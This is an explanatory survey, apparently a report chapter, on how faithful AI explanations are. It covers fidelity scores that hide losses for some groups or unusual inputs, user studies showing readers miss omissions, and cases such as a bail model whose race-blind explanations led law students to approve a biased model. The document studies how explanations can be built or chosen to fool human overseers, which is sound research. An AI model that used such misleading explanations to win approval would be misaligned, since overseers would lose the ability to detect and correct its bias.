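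One study tested labels for SAE features and neurons in four language models. To test whether a label described a feature's effect on output, the researchers generated text while amplifying that feature, then did the same with two random features. A language model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label. Labels based on texts that activate a feature were usually better at predicting when it activates. Labels based on the words a feature makes more likely were usually better at predicting its effects, and the differences were often large, up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining both kinds of evidence generally worked best on both tests.

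A feature's effect can also change with the strength of steering. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature of Qwen3-1.7B whose activating texts suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", meaning a statement by the model that it is only an AI. With the feature unchanged, 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity contained such disclaimers. Amplifying the feature should have produced more of them, but at a moderate strength the model instead began to write like a contemplative philosopher, and only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. At twice that strength, the disclaimers disappeared.

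Suppressing a feature in Gemma-2-2B produced a cleaner switch, from disclaimers to a collective "we". The researchers found no other coherent switch among the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen, which they attribute to the model's writing breaking down at the strengths where a switch might appear. It is therefore unclear how common such features are.

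## Why a good average fidelity score can hide an important loss

Karne found the weakness in Serbian Cyrillic by scoring each language and alphabet separately. A single average over all the sentences would have hidden it. When a surrogate agrees with a model on 95% of inputs, the other 5% may be scattered at random, or they may be inputs of an unfamiliar kind or concern one group of people. An explanation can even lose the one quantity that matters to an overseer, who relies on the explanation to approve or correct the model.

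### Unfamiliar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) simplified parts of small transformers and checked whether the simplified versions still behaved like the originals on new kinds of input.

They first trained two-layer transformers on strings of balanced brackets, such as ([]){}, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the latest unmatched opening bracket. Its second layer does this by computing a list of 32 numbers, called a query, for the current position and another list, called a key, for each position so far. It then attends most to the positions whose keys fit the query. The trained models made no errors on familiar nesting patterns and almost none on new ones. Their accuracy fell to about 75% on strings with deeper nesting than in training.

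The researchers then simplified the keys and queries in two ways common in interpretability work. They either kept only the few strongest directions or replaced each list with the nearest of a few cluster averages. They computed the directions and averages from 1,000 training strings.

With only four directions left, the simplified model made the same predictions as the original on nearly 100% of the familiar patterns, but it often differed on new patterns, which the original handled almost perfectly. Clustering produced the same kind of gap. With eight directions, the simplified model did poorly on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. An analyst who studied only the simplified versions would have underestimated the original model.

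On new patterns, the simplified models tended to attend to a position an even number of places away from the right one. This suggests that they kept the difference between odd and even depths, which is prominent in the keys and queries, but lost some of the information about exact depth. The difference between odd and even was enough for familiar strings.

A simplified model can also be more accurate than the original. In another test, Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to the highest-scoring position, whereas the original spreads its attention over several. The simplified version matched the original on familiar and new patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. There, the original sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention but still made the wrong prediction because it also attended to others. This kind of gap is more worrying for an overseer,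 because someone relying on the simplified version would expect the original to succeed in cases where it fails.

A larger model was trained to predict the next character in Java functions. The researchers simplified its 16 attention heads one at a time and measured agreement, or how often the prediction stayed the same, using only characters that the original model had predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The largest drop came from simplifying a head that seems to copy words from earlier in the function, which left agreement on repeated words at 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages.

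Java functions with deeper nesting showed no discernible gap, perhaps because nearby text in real code also helps to predict brackets. Unfamiliar inputs therefore don't always cause a problem, and it is hard to know in advance which ones will. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might close some gaps, but methods that keep the strongest directions can still drop a weak one that matters only for unusual inputs. These experiments used small models and changed one component at a time, so they don't show how large the gaps would be for an explanation of a whole language model.

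### Different groups of people

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured whether explanations match a model better for some groups than for others. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks on four datasets and explained them with LIME, SHAP and two kinds of global surrogate. One surrogate was a small decision tree and the other a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature. The table shows how many percentage points the agreement between explanation and neural network fell below the overall average for the worst-served group.

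| What the model predicts | Groups | LIME | GAM | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 2, by sex | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam | 5, by race | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care | 2, by sex | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | 2, by race | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The large gaps were mostly in the law-school data, and LIME's figure there is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points over five repetitions. On the medical and criminal-justice data, the gaps were about one point or less. LIME's gaps were also at most two points for logistic regressions, probably because LIME's own formula is linear.

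The group with the least accurate explanations can be the majority. On the income data, LIME's agreement was 20.6 points lower for one sex than for the other, but only 6.9 points below the average. This is possible only if the worse-served sex makes up about two thirds of the people. Men make up about that share of this dataset, so they got the less accurate explanations.

SHAP had no gaps when it used every feature, because its scores then add up to the model's output by construction. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues gave it fewer features. LIME's gaps on the intensive-care data also grew as its explanations got shorter. Short lists of reasons may therefore serve some groups worse than the table suggests.

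Unequal errors can also make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose a lender's model approves 70% of men and 50% of women, while a surrogate approves 65% of men and 60% of women. With equal numbers of men and women, the surrogate could agree with the model on 92.5% of applicants, but its approval gap between men and women is 5 points, while the model's is 20. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that this distortion equals the difference between the groups' average errors. Here the surrogate's approval rate is 5 points too low for men and 10 points too high for women, so the gap shrinks by 15 points.

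The researchers tried to reduce the gaps between groups by fitting the explanations differently. For LIME, they used Just Train Twice, which fits a model, finds the examples it gets wrong, and fits again with more weight on those examples. With neural networks, this reduced the gaps on three datasets but not on the reoffending data. Only the improvement on the income data was statistically significant, at the lenient 10% level. Gaps of one to two points remained. For decision trees, they gave every group the same number of training examples, which barely changed the gaps on most datasets and substantially increased the gap for one intensive-care model.

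Training a fairer neural network had mixed effects. On the law-school data, the average difference in agreement between groups fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points for decision trees, but the difference in AUC, calculated here against the model's own decisions, rose from 5.8 to 7.0 points. Reporting only agreement would make the disparity between groups seem nearly eliminated.

### Equal error, different losses

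Many researchers fit a linear formula, called a readout, to a network's activations to predict something, such as whether a user is asking for something dangerous. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that two sparse reconstructions can have the same error and number of active features but preserve different readouts.

Take two tokens with two activations each, and two reconstructions of them:

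$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat X_1=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat X_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row is a token. Both reconstructions use one active feature per token and no negative amounts, and both have a squared error of $0.5^2=0.25$.

Now fit a readout that should give 1 for the first token and 0 for the second. Deshpande uses ridge regression, which minimizes the average squared error plus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared weights. If a token's only nonzero activation is $t$, the readout for that token predicts

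$$\frac{t^2}{t^2+2\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, the prediction for the first token is 0.5 from the original activations, 0.69 from $\hat X_1$ and 0.5 from $\hat X_2$. So $\hat X_2$ preserves this readout exactly and $\hat X_1$ changes it. The reverse is true for a readout that picks out the second token. The average distortion over all readouts is also the same for both reconstructions, so we can't tell from the error or that average which readout each reconstruction preserves.

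This example is mild, because both reconstructions still contain all the information, and without the penalty every readout would be perfect. The loss is much worse when a code omits something. Suppose activations carry 20 unrelated quantities with equal variance, and a dictionary reproduces 19 of them exactly. It explains 95% of the variance whichever quantity is missing. Few people will mind if that quantity is the length of the sentence, but it could instead be whether the user is asking for help with a crime, and then an overseer can learn nothing about that from the reconstruction.

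Deshpande also tested how much this matters in GPT-2, using three pairs of SAEs. The two SAEs in each pair had the same design and starting point, but one had an extra penalty for changing readouts. Reconstruction error differed by at most 0.31% within each pair, and all six SAEs used about 31 active features per token. The SAEs with the extra penalty distorted readouts 10.6% to 11.4% less than their counterparts.

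The extra penalty clearly improved over two thirds of randomly chosen readouts, but it made about 9% clearly worse. GPT-2 was also 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate at choosing which of two names completes a sentence than it was with the ordinary SAE's reconstructions. Repeating the same training may also change what an SAE preserves, because SAEs with different random starting points can learn different features (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *Position*).

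### Scores that disagree

Different fidelity scores can also rank the same explanations in opposite orders. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) build a model that gives an input with four features a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three lists of attributions for this input on three common tests.

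| Attributions | Top two features | Average squared error for single removals | Score with only the top two | Drop after removing the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 1 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **7** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 6 | **19** |

Each list does best on one test. The first list perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but its top two features alone give a score of only 1, because feature 1 matters mainly in combination with features 3 and 4.

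The three tests disagree because they check different claims. All three are exact, so more data wouldn't settle the disagreement. A reader could take a list of two reasons to mean that these reasons are enough to produce the output, or that the output depends on them. Shanklin and colleagues analyze eight existing criteria and find that the criteria differ in which altered inputs they use, what counts as a good response from the model, and how the results are combined. They argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves these choices open, so people have to justify them by what the explanation is for.

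An explanation's purpose may not settle which reasons it should include. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons in credit refusals by baseline Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 points to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either of the named reasons. If the record of credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

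Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone also fails when two factors are each enough to cause a denial. Correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would count as a reason, as with the email that contained both "prize" and "lottery". Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of these notices is a reason to compare applicants with someone near the approval threshold, but that it doesn't settle how to rank factors that interact. Two lenders could therefore use the same model, report good fidelity scores and give the same applicant different reasons.

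### Correct labels from inaccurate concepts

Some fidelity scores don't measure everything the reader sees. Concept-based explanations of image classifiers usually show the concepts and a number for how important each one is. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) tested two existing fidelity measures on explanations of known quality. They started with the weights of a network's last layer, which explain that layer perfectly. Then they replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the concepts as well.

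The fidelity measure that Zhang and colleagues used for their NMF concepts doesn't depend on the importances, so it still gave 100% agreement and no error when the importances were random. Another measure, from a method called ConceptSHAP, uses a small network trained to rebuild the activations. One version gave 9% agreement for the perfect explanation and 98% for the completely random one.

Kumar and Ahuja propose a measure that is closer to what a reader could do with the explanation. It multiplies the amount of each concept by its importance, adds up the products for each class, and compares the sums with the network's outputs. The measure passed a minimal test, giving the perfect explanation a perfect score and the randomized ones very poor scores.

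They then applied it to existing methods on ResNet50, using five concepts per class and photographs of about 100 kinds of object. In the table, misplaced probability is the share of the total probability that would have to move between classes to match the network's output. MCD and HU-MCD let each concept cover several directions.

| Method | Same top label | Misplaced probability |
|---|---|---|
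| SAE | 99.2% | 0.195 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| Zhang and colleagues' NMF | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |

An explanation can match the network's top label and still misplace most of the probability, because a match only requires that label to rank first. If the network gives "rabbit" a probability of 95%, and the explanation gives it 32% and spreads the rest thinly over other classes, the labels match but 63% of the probability is in the wrong place.

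The measure penalizes even importances that have the right proportions but the wrong overall scale. But scale can't be the whole problem, because the explanations also ranked the classes very differently from the network. The rank correlation, which doesn't depend on overall scale, was at most 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that many methods do badly because they find each class's concepts using only images of that class. Such an explanation may be good enough for someone who wants to know why the network chose "rabbit", but it is poor evidence of how close the network came to choosing something else.

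### What a single number supports

An agreement of 95% describes the average over inputs like those in the test. It also limits how badly an explanation can do on part of those inputs. If a group makes up a share $q$ of them, the worst case is that every disagreement falls within the group, so agreement there is at least

$$1-\frac{0.05}{q}$$

An average fidelity of 95% guarantees at least 90% fidelity for a group that makes up half of the test inputs, and at least 75% for a group that makes up a fifth. It guarantees nothing for a group that makes up a twentieth or less, or for kinds of input that the test didn't include.

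Reporting a score for each group helps, provided the test includes enough people from each. If a surrogate matches the model for all 20 tested members of a group, it could still disagree with the model on up to about 14% of that group, at 95% confidence.

A refused applicant can't tell from a fidelity score of 95% whether the explanation is right about their own case. The score also doesn't show that the explanation is more faithful than one with a lower score on a different test. A low score is often easier to act on. If an explanation is meant to predict the model's decisions and gets 30% of ordinary cases wrong, nobody should use it for that purpose, however well it does on other tests.

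## Whether readers notice what an explanation leaves out

People who receive an explanation rarely see a fidelity score and usually can't run the model, so they have to judge the explanation by reading it. They may recognize a false reason because it contradicts something they know, but they have no such clue when a reason is missing. Someone refused a loan for "high debt" may know that their debts are small, but they can't tell from the notice whether the model also counted their postcode. Most experiments with readers have tested false reasons, and very few have tested missing ones.

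### Soundness and completeness

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) varied the soundness and completeness of explanations separately. They call an explanation sound if everything in it is true of the system, and complete if it describes the whole system. Explaining a surrogate instead of the real model reduces soundness, while showing only part of a correct explanation reduces completeness.

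Researchers built a music recommender and played up to eight recommended songs to each of 17 people, none of whom had a background in computer science. The recommender found 15 listeners with similar tastes, took artists from their playlists, and used 100 decision trees to choose songs by those artists. Participants read explanations on paper and said why they thought the system had picked each song.

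The researchers varied soundness by describing either the real set of trees, a single tree that imitated them, or a tree with only one test. They varied completeness by showing 5, 10 or 15 of the similar listeners, and by including or leaving out the system's confidence and a chart of the whole process. Each participant's score depended on the number of correct statements they made about the system, minus the number of incorrect ones.

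The group with the soundest and most complete explanations earned three of the four highest scores. Completeness seemed to contribute more than soundness, and people whose explanations were sound but incomplete had some of the lowest scores. People with the most complete explanations made an average of 5.5 correct and 4.6 incorrect statements about the song features the system used, compared with 4.3 and 6.3 for everyone else. Soundness made almost no difference to these numbers. People who read about the real trees expressed uncertainty about twice as often.

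Each group had only four or five people, so these results are suggestive at best. The scoring also favored completeness, because people earned credit for describing the process correctly and only those given the most complete explanations received the chart that showed the process.

Kulesza and colleagues also asked participants how accurate the explanations were and whether they included all the important information. The two ratings differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. People with accurate but incomplete explanations rated them slightly more accurate than complete, but so did people with complete but inaccurate ones, so participants evidently couldn't tell which fault their explanations had.

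Some readers did sense that something was wrong. The three lowest trust ratings came from people who saw the tree with one test, and one of these people couldn't understand why the explanations kept mentioning loudness.

Participants also imagined omissions. They all had a complete list of the recommender's inputs, yet every participant at some point assumed that the recommender used other information, such as the singer's tone of voice. One person read the list several times and still asked whether the computer knew the lyrics. If people don't recognize a complete list as complete, their doubts about an incomplete list are weak evidence that they have noticed what is missing.

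### Random and invented reasons

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, tested a much cruder fault. Participants labeled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labeled them again while seeing a classifier's answers. The classifier was right about 97%, 76% or 3% of tweets, depending on the group. Some groups also saw four highlighted words that had strongly influenced the classifier's answer, others saw four random words highlighted, and the rest saw no highlighting. The table shows average ratings from 286 people.

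| Classifier's accuracy | Rating | Faithful words | Random words | No highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Trust | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| | Perceived understanding | 3.9 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| 76% | Trust | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| | Perceived understanding | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| 3% | Trust | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| | Perceived understanding | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

Highlighting random words lowered trust more than highlighting the words the classifier relied on, but only for the classifier with 76% accuracy. For the most accurate classifier, both kinds of highlighting lowered trust slightly, and people who saw random words highlighted felt they understood the classifier almost as well as people who saw the words it relied on. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people watch a classifier more closely when it makes several mistakes. If so, readers may not notice that an explanation is nonsensical as long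 as the model is usually right.

Faithful words did not make people trust the classifier with 3% accuracy. But participants had just labeled the same tweets themselves, so they hardly needed an explanation to see that the classifier got nearly all of them wrong.

Faithful explanations made people more likely to accept the best classifier's rare mistakes. When people had labeled a tweet correctly and this classifier got it wrong, they switched to the wrong label 36% of the time if the highlighted words were faithful, 17% if they were random and 6% if nothing was highlighted. The difference between 36% and 6% was statistically significant, although each person had only about one chance to make such a switch.

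In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) tested explanations that sound sensible but misdescribe the model, which Papenmeier and colleagues had not done. Spillner's team asked 80 people to guess whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had finished first or last. Participants then saw the predictions of an AI that supposedly knew only the artist, country and lyrics, and could change their answers. The researchers had arranged for the predictions to be right half the time. Half of the participants also read explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

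Seven of the 40 people who read these invented explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 who saw only the predictions. A difference of three people could easily be chance. The groups also differed before they saw any predictions, with the explanation group getting 70% of the songs right and the other group 63%. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think the invented explanations discouraged people from following the AI.

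Some of the explanations mentioned the singer's delivery or the tempo, which the AI could not have detected from the lyrics. No participant remarked on this, and a few listed musical qualities among the AI's likely reasons. Most of the 23 participants who commented on plausibility found the explanations at least somewhat plausible. One participant noticed that explanations contradicted each other.

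Comparing explanations may make false ones easier to spot. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) found that people tended to trust a language model's responses whatever kind of explanation came with them, but that false explanations lowered their trust when they ranked several responses. Someone who is refused a loan usually gets only one explanation, so they have nothing to compare it with.

### Explanations that are partly right

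Explanations in use are more likely to be partly right than completely random. Baer, Zhang and colleagues tested how much a partial error matters in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026). They showed 200 people jagged line graphs and asked them to predict whether an AI would label each graph A or B. The label depended on whether one stretch of 30 of the graph's 200 points contained a peak or a valley. The rest of the line had similar peaks and valleys by chance, so participants needed a heatmap to know where to look.

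The researchers simulated the AI, so they knew exactly which points mattered. For one group, the heatmap highlighted the correct stretch of the graph. For the others, they shifted the highlighting sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of that stretch. Everyone practiced on 20 graphs with feedback, then made predictions for 20 more without it.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions | People who could describe the AI's rule |
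|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the correct heatmaps gave people an advantage of 19 percentage points. With 70% overlap, the advantage was only about 4 points, so losing 30% of the overlap removed more than three quarters of the benefit. The effect of a smaller error is less certain. Reducing the overlap from 100% to 85% could lower the advantage by anything from zero to about 15 points. Reducing it from 70% to 55% is very unlikely to lower the advantage by 10 points or more, since there was little left to lose.

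Even the correct heatmaps helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 predicted at least 80% of the labels correctly, while many others did little better than guessing. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule the AI used. When the overlap was 70% or 55%, nobody got more than 75% right.

People's sense of understanding fell much less than their performance. With correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. This dropped to 40% with 70% overlap and 37% with 55% overlap, although most of those who agreed could hardly predict the AI's answers. Within the groups with incorrect heatmaps, people who rated their understanding highly generally predicted no better than people who didn't. Similarly, in the experiment on image concepts, people were as confident about PCA's concepts as about NMF's but matched PCA's half as often.

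Fewer than 35% of the people who saw correct heatmaps agreed that the explanations seemed complete. As with the music recommender, people doubted that an explanation was complete even when it covered everything that mattered.

At 70% overlap, the sliding heatmap highlights nine irrelevant points and leaves out nine relevant ones, so Baer and colleagues can't tell which error caused the harm. A heatmap that highlighted only the other 21 relevant points might have done less harm, since it would not have drawn attention to anything irrelevant.

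### Arguments for only one side

A list of reasons for a decision often leaves out the reasons against it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) included a test of this kind of omission in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited 125 high-school graduates to judge a language model's answers to exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The questions were too hard for most participants to solve. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a small bonus for every correct judgment.

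One group saw only the answers. Each other group also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A different language model wrote the arguments afterward.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
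| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues' data don't support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell correct answers from wrong ones. Every kind of explanation increased the difference between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, and traces increased it as much as two-sided arguments did. Only one-sided arguments made people accept more wrong answers, and only by about 4 points. Each group made roughly 100 judgments of wrong answers, so even a 7-point gap between two groups could easily be chance.

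The clearest test of an omission compares one-sided with two-sided arguments. People accepted 58.0% of wrong answers when they read only the argument in favor and 46.9% when they read both sides. This suggests that readers don't think of the missing objections on their own, but the groups were so small that the 11-point gap could be chance. The omitted material was also evidence about the answer, not about how the model had reached it.

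In 83% of cases, participants rated the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the traces. But the model that wrote those arguments had not produced the answers. Participants seem to have judged how well a text justified an answer, and they had no way to judge whether it described the computation that produced the answer.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people assessed claims with an AI's help and read one of three kinds of explanation, one of which described the AI's uncertainty. The kind of explanation made no detectable difference to how often people followed wrong advice ($p=0.307$), although describing uncertainty might be expected to make them more cautious. Some participants did say the explanations had helped them spot errors in the AI's logic.

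### How much people read

Readers who skip an explanation can't notice what it leaves out. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of presenting explanations and found that many participants barely looked at them. The 283 people in the analysis predicted whether each of 15 university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out, then saw an AI's prediction and made a final choice. Three of the four groups also saw how much each factor had counted toward the AI's prediction, shown as colors in the data table, a bar chart or text.

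In the second round of the study, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one of the explanations. 87% of the participants who received it did not follow it. The researchers concluded that they had hidden it too well. The instruction also appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with every participant's first choice, so people had little reason to read on.

Other measurements also suggest that people read selectively. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation. They also took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. This means that people are least likely to examine the explanation of a prediction they already believe. If a model reaches a plausible prediction for a discriminatory reason, people may not notice the reason even when the explanation includes it.

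Participants' accuracy still rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's predictions, close to the AI's own accuracy of about 73%. They could have achieved this by following the predictions some of the time, without understanding the explanations.

Text explanations took people the longest to read and were also the most persuasive. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read the text switched to the AI's answer in 76.7% of disagreements when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so the text persuaded them without helping them recognize mistakes. People with experience of AI switched in 51.1% of disagreements when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong. They were more selective but also rejected about half of the good advice. The subgroups were small and the researchers chose them after seeing the data, so these comparisons need repeating.

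### The illusion of understanding

Even people who study an explanation carefully may overestimate what they have learned from it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. In the original experiments, people thought they understood devices such as crossbows and bicycles, but rated their understanding lower after they had to explain how the devices worked.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who read SHAP explanations. Participants acted as private lenders and explored a table of loan requests. Colors showed how much each fact about an applicant raised or lowered the predicted risk. Having three or more dependents, for example, lowered one applicant's predicted risk by 7 percentage points from an average of 32%.

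SHAP scores account for the whole prediction, but they give each factor a single value, which hides how the factors interact. The same number of dependents could affect the next applicant's prediction differently.

Forty people took part in supervised video sessions and 107 online on their own. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after exploring the table, after writing down how the model worked, after answering eight questions about its predictions, and after seeing their results. The online group also rated it before seeing any explanations.

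| Average rating of own understanding | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Before the explanations | | 4.33 |
| After exploring them | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing a description | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing the results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Between exploring the explanations and seeing their results, 63% of the supervised group and 72% of the online group lowered their ratings of their own understanding. The lower ratings were justified, since the supervised group answered an average of 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the online group 2.66, when guessing would have produced 1.86. The online group finally rated its understanding lower than it had before seeing any explanation.

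A lower rating after a bad test result is reasonable, so the supervised group's drop after the writing task is better evidence of an illusion. Nearly half of that group lowered their ratings without learning anything new about the model. The online group spent less time writing, and its average rating hardly changed. Answering the questions didn't noticeably reduce confidence in either group. People discovered gaps in their understanding through serious effort or by seeing their mistakes.

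The six supervised participants who thought aloud as they worked all realized that the factors interacted, but they often misjudged how much. Some participants assumed that the model was monotone, with each factor's effect always running in one direction, although nothing in the table indicated this. They called the AI illogical when they found an exception.

Chromik and colleagues did not compare these explanations with a format that displays interactions. Their results therefore show that people can be overconfident with additive explanations, but not that other explanations would reduce this overconfidence. The online participants' rating was already fairly high before they saw any explanation, which suggests that part of the overconfidence had another source.

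### Do people prefer simple explanations?

If people naturally prefer simple explanations, as some evidence suggests, they may be less inclined to ask what a short one omits. In experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, people favored explanations with fewer causes. For example, they tended to explain a patient's two symptoms by one disease that causes both rather than by two separate diseases. Longer explanations also have practical drawbacks. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study of 100 people in which larger explanations slowed participants down and left them less satisfied.

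People seem to judge everyday explanations differently. Psychologists asked 235 people to rate 24 explanations from a Reddit forum where users answer one another's questions in plain language. Explanations that people considered more complex also tended to get higher quality ratings (a correlation of 0.49), as did explanations with more separate causes (0.64).

Since the explanations from Reddit differed in many ways, the psychologists ran a controlled experiment with 90 people and six questions, such as why China's population kept growing under the one-child policy. They wrote two answers to each question that named different causes, and made a third by joining the two. On average, 75 of the 90 people rated the joined answers higher. Most of the joined answers contained more causes than people had earlier said a good answer should include.

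These findings are compatible because the experiments gave people different tasks. Lombrozo told participants that each cause always produced its effect, so once they had one cause, a second added nothing. In everyday life, causes are seldom so reliable, and each additional one makes the outcome seem more certain. People may also welcome a detailed explanation when they only have to rate it but find it tiresome when they have to work with it. But users of the music recommender both rated and worked with their explanations, and those given the most complete ones were the most likely to consider them worth the effort.

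People who like detailed explanations don't necessarily check the details. One of the answers about China gave a falling death rate as a cause, although the rate had risen slightly since the policy began. People also don't necessarily notice gaps, even if they dislike them. The Reddit explanations that people thought had gaps got much lower ratings (a correlation of −0.65), but the ratings had almost no relationship to how many steps an explanation spelled out between cause and outcome (0.08). With only 24 explanations, the analysis could have missed a modest relationship.

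None of these experiments tested whether readers believe or do anything different when a short list of reasons is printed next to a figure for how much the list leaves out.

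## When an inaccurate explanation misleads an overseer, and when it does no harm

Readers often fail to notice what an explanation leaves out, but an omission does harm only if it leads an overseer to a worse decision. The overseer might approve a model they would otherwise have rejected, or accept a wrong answer they would otherwise have caught. Researchers have tested such decisions with law students, doctors and people who screen funding applications.

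### A biased bail model

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) asked 41 law students whether they would deploy a model that advises judges on bail. The model predicts whether a defendant will flee or commit another crime if released, and has separate rules for African Americans. For example, it rates an African American man as risky if he doesn't pay rent, but rates defendants of other races as risky only if they have a previous felony.

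The students had said in a survey that such a model should ignore race and gender and consider past jail terms and missed court dates, but the model did the opposite. Each student then saw either the model's own rules or one of three sets of rules that imitated it.

| What students saw | Agreement with the model | Students who would deploy it |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
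| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

The explanations had almost the same fidelity scores, but students rejected the model when the rules included race and gender and mostly accepted it when they didn't. Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but a difference between one in ten and seven in ten is unlikely to be chance. The students' written reasons also focused on race and gender. They made this mistake even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations showed only correlations.

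An explanation can omit race and still match the model because other facts about a defendant partly reveal race, just as $x_1$ could stand in for $x_2$ in the toy surrogate $5x_1$. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove a limit on how much accuracy the omission costs:

$$\text{disagreement without race}\;\le\;L+2\epsilon_R+\epsilon_A$$

Here $L$ is the disagreement between the model and its best unrestricted explanation, $\epsilon_R$ is the disagreement between the model and the best model of any complexity that ignores race, and $\epsilon_A$ is the extra error from explaining that race-blind model without mentioning race. If $L$ is 1%, $\epsilon_R$ is 2% and $\epsilon_A$ is 1%, some readable explanation that never mentions race agrees with the biased model on at least 94% of defendants.

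An overseer therefore can't rule out bias by demanding a higher fidelity score. A better check is to give the model pairs of defendants who differ only in race and compare the predictions. Six more students were able to explore several explanations, including some that showed the model's behavior separately by race, and only one of them would have deployed the model.

Revealing a bias can change decisions, though the new decisions aren't always better. Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people acting as lenders overrode an AI more often when explanations revealed that it penalized non-White or female borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes another experiment, in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely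 to override an AI when the explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted factors relevant to the task, but those overrides were no more accurate.

### Chest X-rays

An overseer who judges single answers needs to know which ones are wrong. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Fool Me Once?* with 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each examined 80 X-rays, and for each one an AI suggested a finding such as pneumonia. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. For 20 of the X-rays the suggestion came with no explanation, for 20 with a heatmap, for 20 with a written explanation, and for 20 with both.

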